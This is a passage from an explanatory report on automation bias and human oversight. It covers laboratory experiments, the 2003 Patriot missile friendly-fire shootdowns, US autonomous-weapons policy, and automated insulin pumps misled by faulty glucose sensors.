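People can distrust a machine and still follow it. The students in Skitka's experiment thought about 82% of the computer's instructions were correct, when 94% were, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. The nurses also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Asking staff how much they trust a machine is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do when it is wrong.

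### Five proposed causes

Workload may contribute to the misses, because a busy person has less time to check, but it doesn't fully explain them. Skitka's unaided students had the same steering task and missed only 3% of the critical events. The students with the computer didn't steer any better or find the work any easier, which suggests they didn't use the attention they saved on the gauges to steer. Many seem to have felt that watching was now the computer's job, and those who felt this most strongly made more errors of both kinds. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that workload and stress can raise or lower automation bias.

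*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which operators pay less attention as a machine becomes more reliable. The medical experiments don't show this pattern. AI errors misled a much smaller share of the pathologists, whose model was wrong 2.3% of the time, than of Dratsch's radiologists, whose system was wrong 30% of the time. But these experiments differ in too many other ways to refute the theory that reliability makes people less watchful. A proper test would change only the failure rate.

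Time pressure could explain the behaviour of the volunteers in the smoke, but the virtual emergency also had a countdown, and half of the people let down by the robot stopped using it. In the first round, before anyone knew how well the robot worked, 70% of people chose it when survival was at stake, compared with 85% when money was at stake. This is weak evidence against the idea that an emergency automatically makes people comply, because the robots looked different in the two versions.

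There is better evidence that the way a machine presents its advice matters. When the language model's correct answers came with a supporting citation, 77% of physicians who had been wrong switched to them, compared with 34% without one. But when the model was wrong, the share of physicians who kept their own correct answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. A robot's appearance seems to matter less. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found no difference between a physical robot and one on a screen, and only slightly more trust in the most humanlike version than in the least.

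People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. But an independent check helps only if people use it. Skitka's students had perfect gauges in front of them, and the airline pilots could have checked five other signs of fire.

### What reduces the errors

Skitka tested several countermeasures in a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Teaching them about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them worked best. Students with ordinary training followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average, and those given this lesson followed 2.59, about a third fewer. The lesson did not reduce missed events. Unlike a wrong instruction, an unannounced event gives a person nothing to check.

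Neither ordering students to verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a reliable effect. But a simple warning about errors can help. In 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* described an experiment in which 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease. The researchers told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was correct 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. Students who were warned of errors adopted less of the AI's bias.

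Adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's experiment. But the "co-pilot" watched the same screen and had multiplication problems to solve, so both people could rely on the same computer and on each other. A reviewer who answers without seeing the machine's advice or the first person's decision might do better, but this would require a second full review. Imposing accountability didn't help Mosier's pilots either. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more often, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

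Training with deliberate faults gives people experience of the machine being wrong. The robot studies are the closest test of this approach, and their results conflict. One bad performance halved later use of the robot in the virtual building but had no visible effect in the smoke experiment. Seeing a robot take a wrong turn on the way to a meeting may not prepare people to doubt it in a fire. The Christian Science Monitor quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency stopped people from following. This suggests that trainers should stage faults in the situations where staff will have to catch them.

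Explanations can make people more likely to follow a machine that is wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations that contained errors increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they were shown. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if the robot explained itself.

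An explanation is more useful if it shows people where to look. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) gave people advice on 24 chest X-rays, and the advice was wrong for six of them. The study found that explanations people could compare with the image helped them check the visual evidence. But people can look in the right place and still reach the wrong conclusion, so more checking does not guarantee fewer errors.

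There is less evidence that showing the machine's uncertainty helps. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that Dratsch suggested it as a safeguard, but his experiment did not test it. The autism study's team also plans to add it. It can help only if the machine tends to be less certain when it is wrong. If a system mistakes a closed lane for an open one and reports 99% confidence, the display will make the error more persuasive.

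Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer may not keep their judgement independent. Holbrook's participants had already judged whether a simulated target was an enemy or a civilian when the robot disagreed at random, and they still often reversed their decisions. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion first or used it as a second opinion, which suggests that the order matters less than one might expect. Recording people's first answers does at least show each disagreement, so an organisation can send those cases to someone else. But the person then has to do the whole task unaided every time, so the machine saves no work.

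Many of these experiments did not report how much time a countermeasure took or how much good advice it made people reject, though both matter. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, even without a safeguard to slow them down. When the machine is usually right, a warning that makes people reject even a few correct suggestions can add more errors than it prevents.

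### From an hour in the laboratory to months at work

These experiments show that people, including professionals, can follow a machine against evidence in plain view. The percentages they measured are much less likely to carry over to routine supervision. The students in Skitka's experiment met a machine failure about every six minutes. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day with a machine that errs once in 1,000 would meet about one error a month, and might see no reason to keep looking. Professionals also have more at stake than volunteers and know their machines better, which may make them more careful.

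Long use can also weaken the skills that people need to catch an error, as Bainbridge predicted in her account of the irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that even experts rely on AI too much, especially when a task lies slightly outside their field. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An organisation that plans to have staff take over when a machine fails therefore cannot assume that they will judge as they did before they used the machine.

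Road studies, including the month-long trial in which drivers became less engaged, suggest that people pay less attention the longer they use an automated system. A short test could therefore make supervisors look more reliable than they will be six months later. People are also slower to take over from a machine when they have turned to other work. Saghafian and colleagues cite research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task, far more time than a safety driver would have.

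An employer can measure the problem by mixing recorded cases with known answers into ordinary work. Motional's remote staff, for example, approve or change plans that its cars propose. The company could occasionally send them a recorded scene with a bad plan and count how often they approve it. It would also have to include good plans and count how often staff reject them. The answers wouldn't affect anyone on the road, and the company could repeat the test every few months to see whether staff were becoming less careful. The test might make staff more watchful, which would make the road a little safer but would also make the results look better than staff's usual performance.

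## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: seconds to judge a machine's warning

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to judge a warning and very little to check it against, whereas the students in Skitka's flight simulator could check the computer against gauges that were always right. The crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its pilot and navigator. In April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

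A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air with radar and launches missiles to intercept them. Its main task in the Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles, which coast towards their target on a high arc after their engines burn out. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot crews were not assigned to shoot at aircraft.

### The Tornado

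The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, and it had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them.

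The crew's one quick check was "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and the inquiry found that they had complied with those rules.

The IFF check gave the crew less independent evidence than it seemed to, because Patriot's computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission.

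Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, which the battery couldn't check because it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. But if the power failure disabled all of the Tornado's IFF equipment, the aircraft couldn't have answered a query for the simpler code either.

A person with a wider view of the airspace would have been a better check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the machine fired without a person. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

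Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado as well. Its flight path was changing, and the inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

Much less is public about the second loss. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White of Abilene, Texas. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. That aircraft was White's, since the Tornado had been shown with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. This error was arguably worse than the Tornado's misclassification, because the battery was there to destroy ballistic missiles.

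The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not give the crew's decision time, the checks they made or the state of White's IFF. The board did find that, across the incidents, encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" and air-defence units did not reliably share their radar data. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", in the board's words, with only a weak link to its own battalion.

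In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar, Fox News reported. According to the board, the attackers thought the battery was an enemy missile system.

### Four kinds of error

The Tornado's loss is documented well enough to separate the errors that led to it.

| Kind of error | What went wrong | What investigators wanted instead |
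|---|---|---|
| Classification | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending jet matched them | Tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's IFF failed without telling its crew, and the battery lacked one set of codes | A cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with controllers after take-off |
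| Training | Crews practised on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms | Training that prepares operators to take more control |
| Command | Planners set return routes without allowing for the Patriots' positions, and the rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft | Closer coordination of airspace and safe corridors for returning aircraft |

These safeguards partly depended on each other. Aircrews had a procedure to follow if their IFF failed, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure. Because the cockpit gave no warning, the crew lost the protection of both the IFF and the procedure.

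The Defense Science Board's findings suggest that an accident of this general kind was likely, although the exact combination of circumstances may have been "unique", as FlightGlobal reported the ministry called it. Training exercises had already shown that encrypted IFF performed poorly, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Leaving a known fault uncorrected was a basic failure of field monitoring.

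### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a ratio that makes warnings from even a very accurate system unreliable.

Suppose the computer recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile (a rate invented for illustration). Over 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would give 41 false warnings and nine true ones, so 82% of its warnings would be false. If it mistook only one flight in 10,000, it would give about four false warnings, and nearly a third of its warnings would still be false.

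According to the board's summary, Patriots fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one target in five was friendly. A warning of an anti-radiation missile deserved even more doubt, because the summary does not mention Iraq firing any.

The crew could not measure the Tornado's flight path better than the radar could, but they could have known that the sky was full of friendly jets, many of them returning to a nearby base. To use that knowledge to judge the warning within a minute, they would have needed practice in treating warnings as probably false.

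### What the crew were really deciding

Kahn and colleagues, whose study for Georgetown University compares Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS system, explain that Patriot has separate settings for identifying radar tracks and for firing. An operator can decide whether a track is friendly, unknown or hostile, or leave that to the computer. In semi-automatic engagement mode, a form of human approval, the computer then ranks the threats and an operator orders each launch. In automatic engagement mode, a form of human supervision, the computer launches at any target that meets the set criteria unless an operator stops it.

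In some of the 2003 incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. Identifying the object was the harder part of the decision, and the computer had already done that. Once the crew accepted that an anti-radiation missile was heading for them, firing was the obvious response.

Requiring human approval usually protects people because nothing happens until somebody agrees, but here doing nothing also seemed dangerous. If the warning was true, a crew who hesitated could lose their radar and perhaps their lives. If it was false, firing would harm people they couldn't see. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained operators is in effect fully automatic. That slightly overstates the Tornado case, because the crew could still have waited, and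 waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown.

### Does the Navy train its crews to trust machines less?

Like Patriot, the AEGIS system that defends US warships can identify targets and launch missiles without a person's order, but the Army and Navy have used this automation very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said Army training favoured "rote drills" over judgement. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that a missing IFF answer might just mean faulty equipment, and told them to get as many other units as possible to look at the contact.

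Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can build in automation bias or guard against it. This is plausible because the British inquiry independently listed training and firing doctrine among the causes of the Tornado's loss, and in Skitka's experiments a lesson on automation errors led students to follow fewer wrong instructions.

But the Navy's approach did not prevent a far deadlier mistake. On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly indicated a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* a year earlier.

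Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation. The evidence for that is weak, because the crew seem to have misread or missed what AEGIS showed them rather than seen it and refused to believe it. People who expect an attack can misread a display whether or not they trust the machine.

The dates also weaken the comparison. The manual that best illustrates the Navy's scepticism came out three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it may reflect lessons from that event rather than what the ship's crew had learned. Much like the Army's practice, the manual required sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF answer came. A Navy crew with one minute to judge a Tornado that sent no IFF reply might also have fired.

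The two services were also doing different jobs. In 2003, the Patriots' main task was to stop ballistic missiles, which allow little time, and about 60 Patriot units operated beneath a huge number of friendly flights. A cruiser has more people to examine a track, but the *Vincennes* was in the middle of a sea battle. Comparing error rates would require knowing how often each system encountered a friendly or civilian aircraft and how often its crew correctly held their fire. The death tolls, three in two Patriot incidents and 290 in one AEGIS incident, reflect the size of the aircraft more than doctrine.

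The Pentagon could test this further in a simulator by showing Army and Navy crews the same tracks, including friendly aircraft with broken IFF, and varying only their instructions. It would have to count the real missiles they let through as well as the friendly aircraft they shot down, since a crew that never fired would never hit a friendly aircraft.

### When a missile leaves no time

The same automation did its main job well. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

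Simple physics shows why the Army wanted speed. If we ignore air resistance, a missile on the most efficient path to a target at distance *R* is in flight for about √(2*R*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 150 kilometres, that is

√(2 × 150,000 / 9.81) ≈ 175 seconds

Suppose the radar needs a minute to find and track the missile and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it (both invented figures). The crew would then have at most 85 seconds to decide, or 8.5 seconds per missile if ten arrived together. At that pace a person could only press the button without judging the threat, so requiring approval would only add delay.

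The board accepted that this argument held for heavy missile attacks, which Patriot's automatic operation was designed to handle, but objected that Iraq did not attack that way. There were nine engagements in a month, and most crews had long quiet periods with many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board therefore recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarised the finding as saying that the machine had too much autonomy.

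Whether to wait depends on how likely the warning is to be true. As an invented example, suppose half of all warnings are false, and a 20-second delay would expose four-fifths of the false ones but let through a tenth of the real missiles. For every 100 warnings, waiting would save 40 friendly aircraft and let five missiles through. For a battery protecting only itself, these numbers would strongly favour waiting. If the missiles might carry chemical warheads, as coalition commanders feared in 2003, five could be too many.

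A better arrangement would let the machine fire on its own only at targets that could not be aircraft. The missile in the example would reach a height of about 37 kilometres, far above any fighter, so a person could add little to a reliable track at that height. A descending object at 18,000 feet could be a jet, so the crew should have to look for other evidence before firing. This rule would not have helped White if the radar had tracked his aircraft wrongly, and a missile on a low path would still force a quick decision. Future wars may also be harder than Iraq, because the board expected Patriot crews to face missiles and enemy aircraft at the same time.

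### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under it, operators don't have to control a weapon constantly, but the weapon must let them and their commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this phrase has no formal definition, and US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation.

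The policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in it. New autonomous weapons had to pass a senior review unless they were exempt. The current directive keeps that approach and exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the reviews to be transparent and waivers to be rare, and objects that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

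The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode seems to meet that definition even when the operator cannot independently identify the target. The category is based on who gives the order, which the Pentagon can verify more easily than whether that person could have recognized a misidentified target.

The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June, in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, that the president was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until around early September, to review and update the directive. No revised version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still seems to apply.

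The United States also says it has reached an understanding with China. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower statement from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower wording would not cover firing one air-defence missile, which is hardly a major operation.

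Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Even a binding rule in Bessent's broader wording would not have protected the Tornado, because the people in the Patriot battery were involved and chose to fire.

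## Automated insulin pumps: a device that doses its user every few minutes

The Patriot crew's only quick check relied on evidence that their computer had already taken into account. People who use automated insulin pumps can face the same problem. They usually have hours to notice a mistake, but they and the pump rely on the same glucose sensor, so a fault in it can mislead both.

Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none and need to take it, as do some people with type 2. Too much insulin can push glucose so low that a person passes out or dies. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, in which the body burns fat instead of glucose and acids build up in the blood. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and they call the share of the day a person spends there "time in range".

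### One evening with a late meal entry

A sensor on the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. Software predicts future levels, and the pump raises or lowers the flow of insulin under the skin. Control-IQ, a system from the American company Tandem, adjusts the dose every five minutes and can also give a larger correction dose up to once an hour.

An automated insulin pump operates under human supervision, because it acts without waiting for approval and the user can override it. The user also has to tell the pump about meals, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it.

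Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a woman's glucose by 50 mg/dL, or covers 10 grams of carbohydrate. All the numbers here are invented.

| Time | Sensor reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | 120, steady | She eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and forgets to announce it |
| 7:30 | 160, rising | The software raises her background insulin from 1 to 1.8 units an hour |
| 8:00 | 210, rising | The software predicts 230 and gives a correction of 1.4 units |
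| 8:15 | 225 | She remembers the meal |

Lowering blood glucose from 230 to a target of 110 would take 2.4 units of insulin, but the software gives only 60% of that as a precaution. By 8:15 the pump has delivered about two extra units for a meal that needed six.

If she now enters all 60 grams and the pump gives six more units, she will have had two units too many, and her glucose would fall to 100 below where it started, a life-threatening 20. The pump can stop her background insulin, but it can't remove what it has already delivered. Pausing for an hour would withhold one unit and leave her at about 70. Entering only 40 grams would have given her the right total. Working out the right dose requires both the time she ate, which only she knows, and the pump's record of what it gave.

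Many of these pumps use conventional control algorithms rather than the kind of software driverless cars use, which has learned from examples. One common type, model predictive control, uses equations to forecast how glucose would respond to different doses, chooses the best dose and repeats the calculation at the next reading. Tauschmann, Allen and colleagues tested a controller of this type in 12 adolescents (*Sensor Life and Overnight Closed Loop*, 2016). Some products also adjust a few settings as they record how much insulin the user needs.

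Learned models are more often used alongside the controller than inside it. Researchers have trained software to detect pump faults and trained neural networks to predict glucose or imitate a conventional controller. A conventional algorithm is easier to inspect than a learned one, but it will calculate the wrong dose if the glucose reading is wrong.

### What a trial found

The largest trial of automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes, 2IQP, randomly assigned 319 people in the US and Canada to use Control-IQ+ or continue their usual insulin treatment for 13 weeks. Both groups wore glucose sensors. According to the American College of Physicians (2025), average time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64% with the automated system and from 51% to 52% without it. The automated group therefore gained 15 percentage points more, or about 3.6 hours a day. One person, who was using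 the automated system, had a severe low, meaning one that required another person's help.

One event can't show whether automation makes severe lows more or less common. Smaller trials can't show this either. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 12-week trial with 46 people on automation and 40 in a control group, recorded no severe lows in either group.

Pooling trials helps only a little. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 analysis, estimated that the risk of severe low blood sugar was 1.7 times as high with automation, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a reduction of more than a third to an increase of more than fourfold. It also counted seven cases of ketoacidosis with automation and one without. A blocked or detached tube could explain some such cases, since pump users often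 have no long-acting insulin in reserve. The one case in the 12-week trial had a cause of this kind.

### What routine use adds, and who is missing from it

The largest recent study of routine use covered 101,629 people with the MiniMed 780G pump in Europe, the Middle East and Africa between August 2020 and August 2023. Their glucose was in range 72.3% of the time, according to MiniMed, the pump's maker. It was below 70 mg/dL 2.0% of the time, or about 29 minutes a day, and below 54 mg/dL 0.4% of the time, or about six minutes a day.

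These figures don't include severe lows, because a sensor can't record whether somebody needed help. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* tracked them through monthly surveys of 3,061 users over a year. Adults reported 9.8 severe lows per 100 people a year, compared with 29.5 in older data. Ketoacidosis fell from 9.8 cases to 1.5, the opposite of what the pooled trials in young people suggested.

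The survey recorded many more events than the trials, but it had no control group, and people who volunteer for a year of surveys may be unusually careful. The researchers also excluded 1,194 surveys that did not meet their definitions, roughly three and a half times the number of events they kept. If the older data were checked less strictly, that difference accounts for part of the apparent improvement. The trials had a proper comparison but only eight cases of ketoacidosis, so neither source is conclusive.

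Data from routine use cover more ordinary users, longer periods and more kinds of problems than trial data. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, a review, found that results in routine use were similar to those in the main trials. This is reassuring because people in trials get more training and attention than most patients.

But such studies include only users who keep sharing data. *Real-World Evidence of Omnipod® 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Use* (2024) covered 69,902 people who had at least 90 days of data and at least 220 sensor readings on three-quarters of those days. Someone who stopped using the pump after a frightening first month would not qualify. The MiniMed study required only ten days of readings, which excludes fewer people.

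Suppose 1,000 people start using a pump. The 800 who stay and share their data spend 72% of their time in range, while the other 200 spend 50%. The published figure would be 72%, but the true average would be 67.6%. The missing people could also be doing well and dislike sharing data, so the bias can't be calculated from the published results. A company could estimate it by contacting a random sample of those who stopped.

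Comparisons between settings have a related weakness. MiniMed users on the recommended settings spent 78.8% of their time in the target glucose range, but people who choose those settings may also be better at announcing meals.

A faulty sensor can make the results look better than they are. If it reads 60 mg/dL too low, a true level of 230 appears as 170, and the database counts it as time in range.

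### When the pump and the user trust the same faulty sensor

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction covering about three million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the US. A fault on one production line had caused some sensors to give readings lower than the wearer's true glucose. The company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault. Fifty-seven of the severe events and none of the deaths were in the US.

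By 7 January 2026, reported serious injuries had reached 860 and the number of deaths had not changed, according to *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, classed the recall as its most serious type. These figures count reports of harm associated with the fault, so they do not prove that a sensor caused every injury or death.

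Many people use these sensors without an automated pump and decide on each dose themselves, but the fault also affected automated pumps. The *Safety notice* from Luxembourg's Health Directorate covers sensors used with CamAPS FX, the software that controls the YpsoPump. In New Zealand, Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* (2026) reports that false low readings could make that system reduce insulin while glucose was rising. Health authorities there had received reports of people in intensive care with ketoacidosis. The published totals of injuries and deaths don't show how many of the people affected used automated pumps.

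Neither the pump nor its user catches the fault, because it leads both to the same mistake. Suppose the woman from the earlier example has a true glucose of 250 mg/dL, but her sensor shows 65. The pump stops her background insulin, and she eats 20 grams of sugar, as she should for a real low. The sugar adds about 100 mg/dL, and two hours without background insulin adds another 100, so she is heading for 450. If the sensor now shows 75, her treatment seems to have worked.

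In the earlier formula for human review, the share of the machine's errors that she catches is close to zero. Even if she carefully checks the pump, the phone and the alarm, all three rely on the same measurement.

A milder version of this happens without any manufacturing fault. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a 2026 report on one child, describes false low glucose readings caused by pressure on the sensor. The pump cut the insulin, and glucose often rose afterwards. The child's caregiver did less dosing but spent more time watching the system and interpreting what it did.

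The same fault can mislead field monitoring that relies on the pump's logs. They would show a low reading followed by less insulin, as they would if the pump were working correctly. Abbott says in its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* that it learned of the problem from users who reported incorrect low readings, but in its November announcement it credited internal testing. These accounts could both be true if the complaints prompted the tests.

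Some of those warnings came months earlier. Dagens Diabetes' *Att ha för hög tilltro till teknik kan vara farligt i sig* collects Swedish reports, including one from September 2025 about a specialist nurse who had alerted the regulator after false low readings led a patient to eat carbohydrates and sugar. On 22 September, Sweden's regulator published a notice from Abbott telling users to stop using certain Libre 3 Plus sensors. If the notice concerned the same fault, American users were warned nine weeks later.

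### Why a drop of blood is better evidence

For a fingerstick test, the user pricks a finger and puts a drop of blood on a chemical strip in a separate meter. The result doesn't depend on the sensor, its production line or the pump's software, so the meter is unlikely to give a falsely low reading at the same time as the sensor.

*Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience*, a study from July 2026, quotes a woman whose sensor kept warning that she was "urgently low", although she didn't feel low. She pricked her finger and found her glucose was 400. She said treating the supposed low could easily have led to ketoacidosis.

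The FDA and Abbott advise a fingerstick when readings don't match symptoms or expectations. This depends on the user noticing the mismatch, and a sleeping user may not. Some people who have had diabetes for years no longer feel when their blood sugar is low, so they can't assume an alarm is false because they feel fine.

A fingerstick before every treatment would catch more errors, but it would make the sensor, which is meant to replace routine blood tests, much less convenient. It could also delay sugar for someone who really is low. One snack taken for a false low usually does limited harm, but repeated snacks and hours of reduced insulin can be dangerous. A fingerstick is therefore most justified when a low keeps coming back or doesn't respond to treatment as expected.

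An accurate glucose reading can fail to reveal ketoacidosis. *Risks and Benefits of SGLT-2 Inhibitors for Type 1 Diabetes Patients* describes a 23-year-old woman who began taking a drug that makes the kidneys remove glucose. Her automated pump cut her daily insulin by 49%, and she developed ketoacidosis two weeks after starting the drug. A ketone test could have shown the danger because it measures the acids themselves, but a fingerstick test would have been as misleading as the pump's sensor, since both measure glucose.

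### Alarms that are usually false

When an alarm is nearly always false, users learn to ignore it. This is alarm fatigue, and better detection alone may not solve it.

*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* (2017) describes software that looks for failures in the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body. On data from 20 patients, it caught 71.8% of failures and gave 0.28 false alarms a day, or about 102 a year. If a user's tube failed once a month (an invented rate), the software would catch between eight and nine failures a year, and only about one alarm in 13 would be real. Making the software more sensitive would catch more failures but would normally add false alarms.

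Users can also miss or misunderstand recall messages. On 28 November 2025, Medsafe's *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* told New Zealand's clinicians that they need not contact patients, because an app would have done so. But Pinnacle Health reported that some users had not received or understood the warnings, and that affected sensors had probably gone out after the recall. Health services then began contacting roughly 1,800 people. The supplier, Mediray, offered this sensor only to people with publicly funded automated insulin systems, whose pumps would act on a false reading.

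In June 2026, Medsafe's manager, Chris James, asked how many people dismiss an alert without looking (McBeth, 2026, *Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts*). Medsafe now expects companies to report back after a recall. It depends heavily on what they tell it, because it has three people overseeing every medical device in use in the country. The company needs to know who has checked their sensor so that somebody can telephone the rest, and a count of delivered messages would not show that.

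### How much trust is too much?

The pump is designed to make most decisions, so leaving them to it is not in itself over-trust. In early data from 40,320 Control-IQ+ users, most of them seldom used optional features such as temporary changes to their background insulin, yet typical time in range was 71.4%.

Skipping meal announcements is riskier. Close Concerns, a diabetes news service, summarises a study of 202 young people in Philadelphia who gave themselves only 2.2 doses a day. Time in range was 55% for those using Control-IQ and 47% for those using Omnipod 5, well below the roughly 70% found in the large studies. The researchers did not assign the pumps at random, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect who used each pump. The study also does not show why users skipped doses. Some may have trusted the pump to make up for missed doses, but the study was about children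 who struggled to dose regularly despite being taught why it mattered.

The Abbott fault is a clearer test of trust, because following the device was the mistake. Dagens Diabetes reported that Helena Henriksson of Sweden's medical products regulator warned that too much trust in technology can itself be dangerous. She is right, but the right level of trust is hard to set. A low reading is normally a good reason to eat sugar quickly, and users who doubted every reading would miss real lows. The woman who measured 400 now tends to go by her symptoms and gut feeling, which can also be wrong.

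### Reports to the FDA, and changes it approves in advance

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while patients and individual doctors can report voluntarily through the MedWatch programme. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database.

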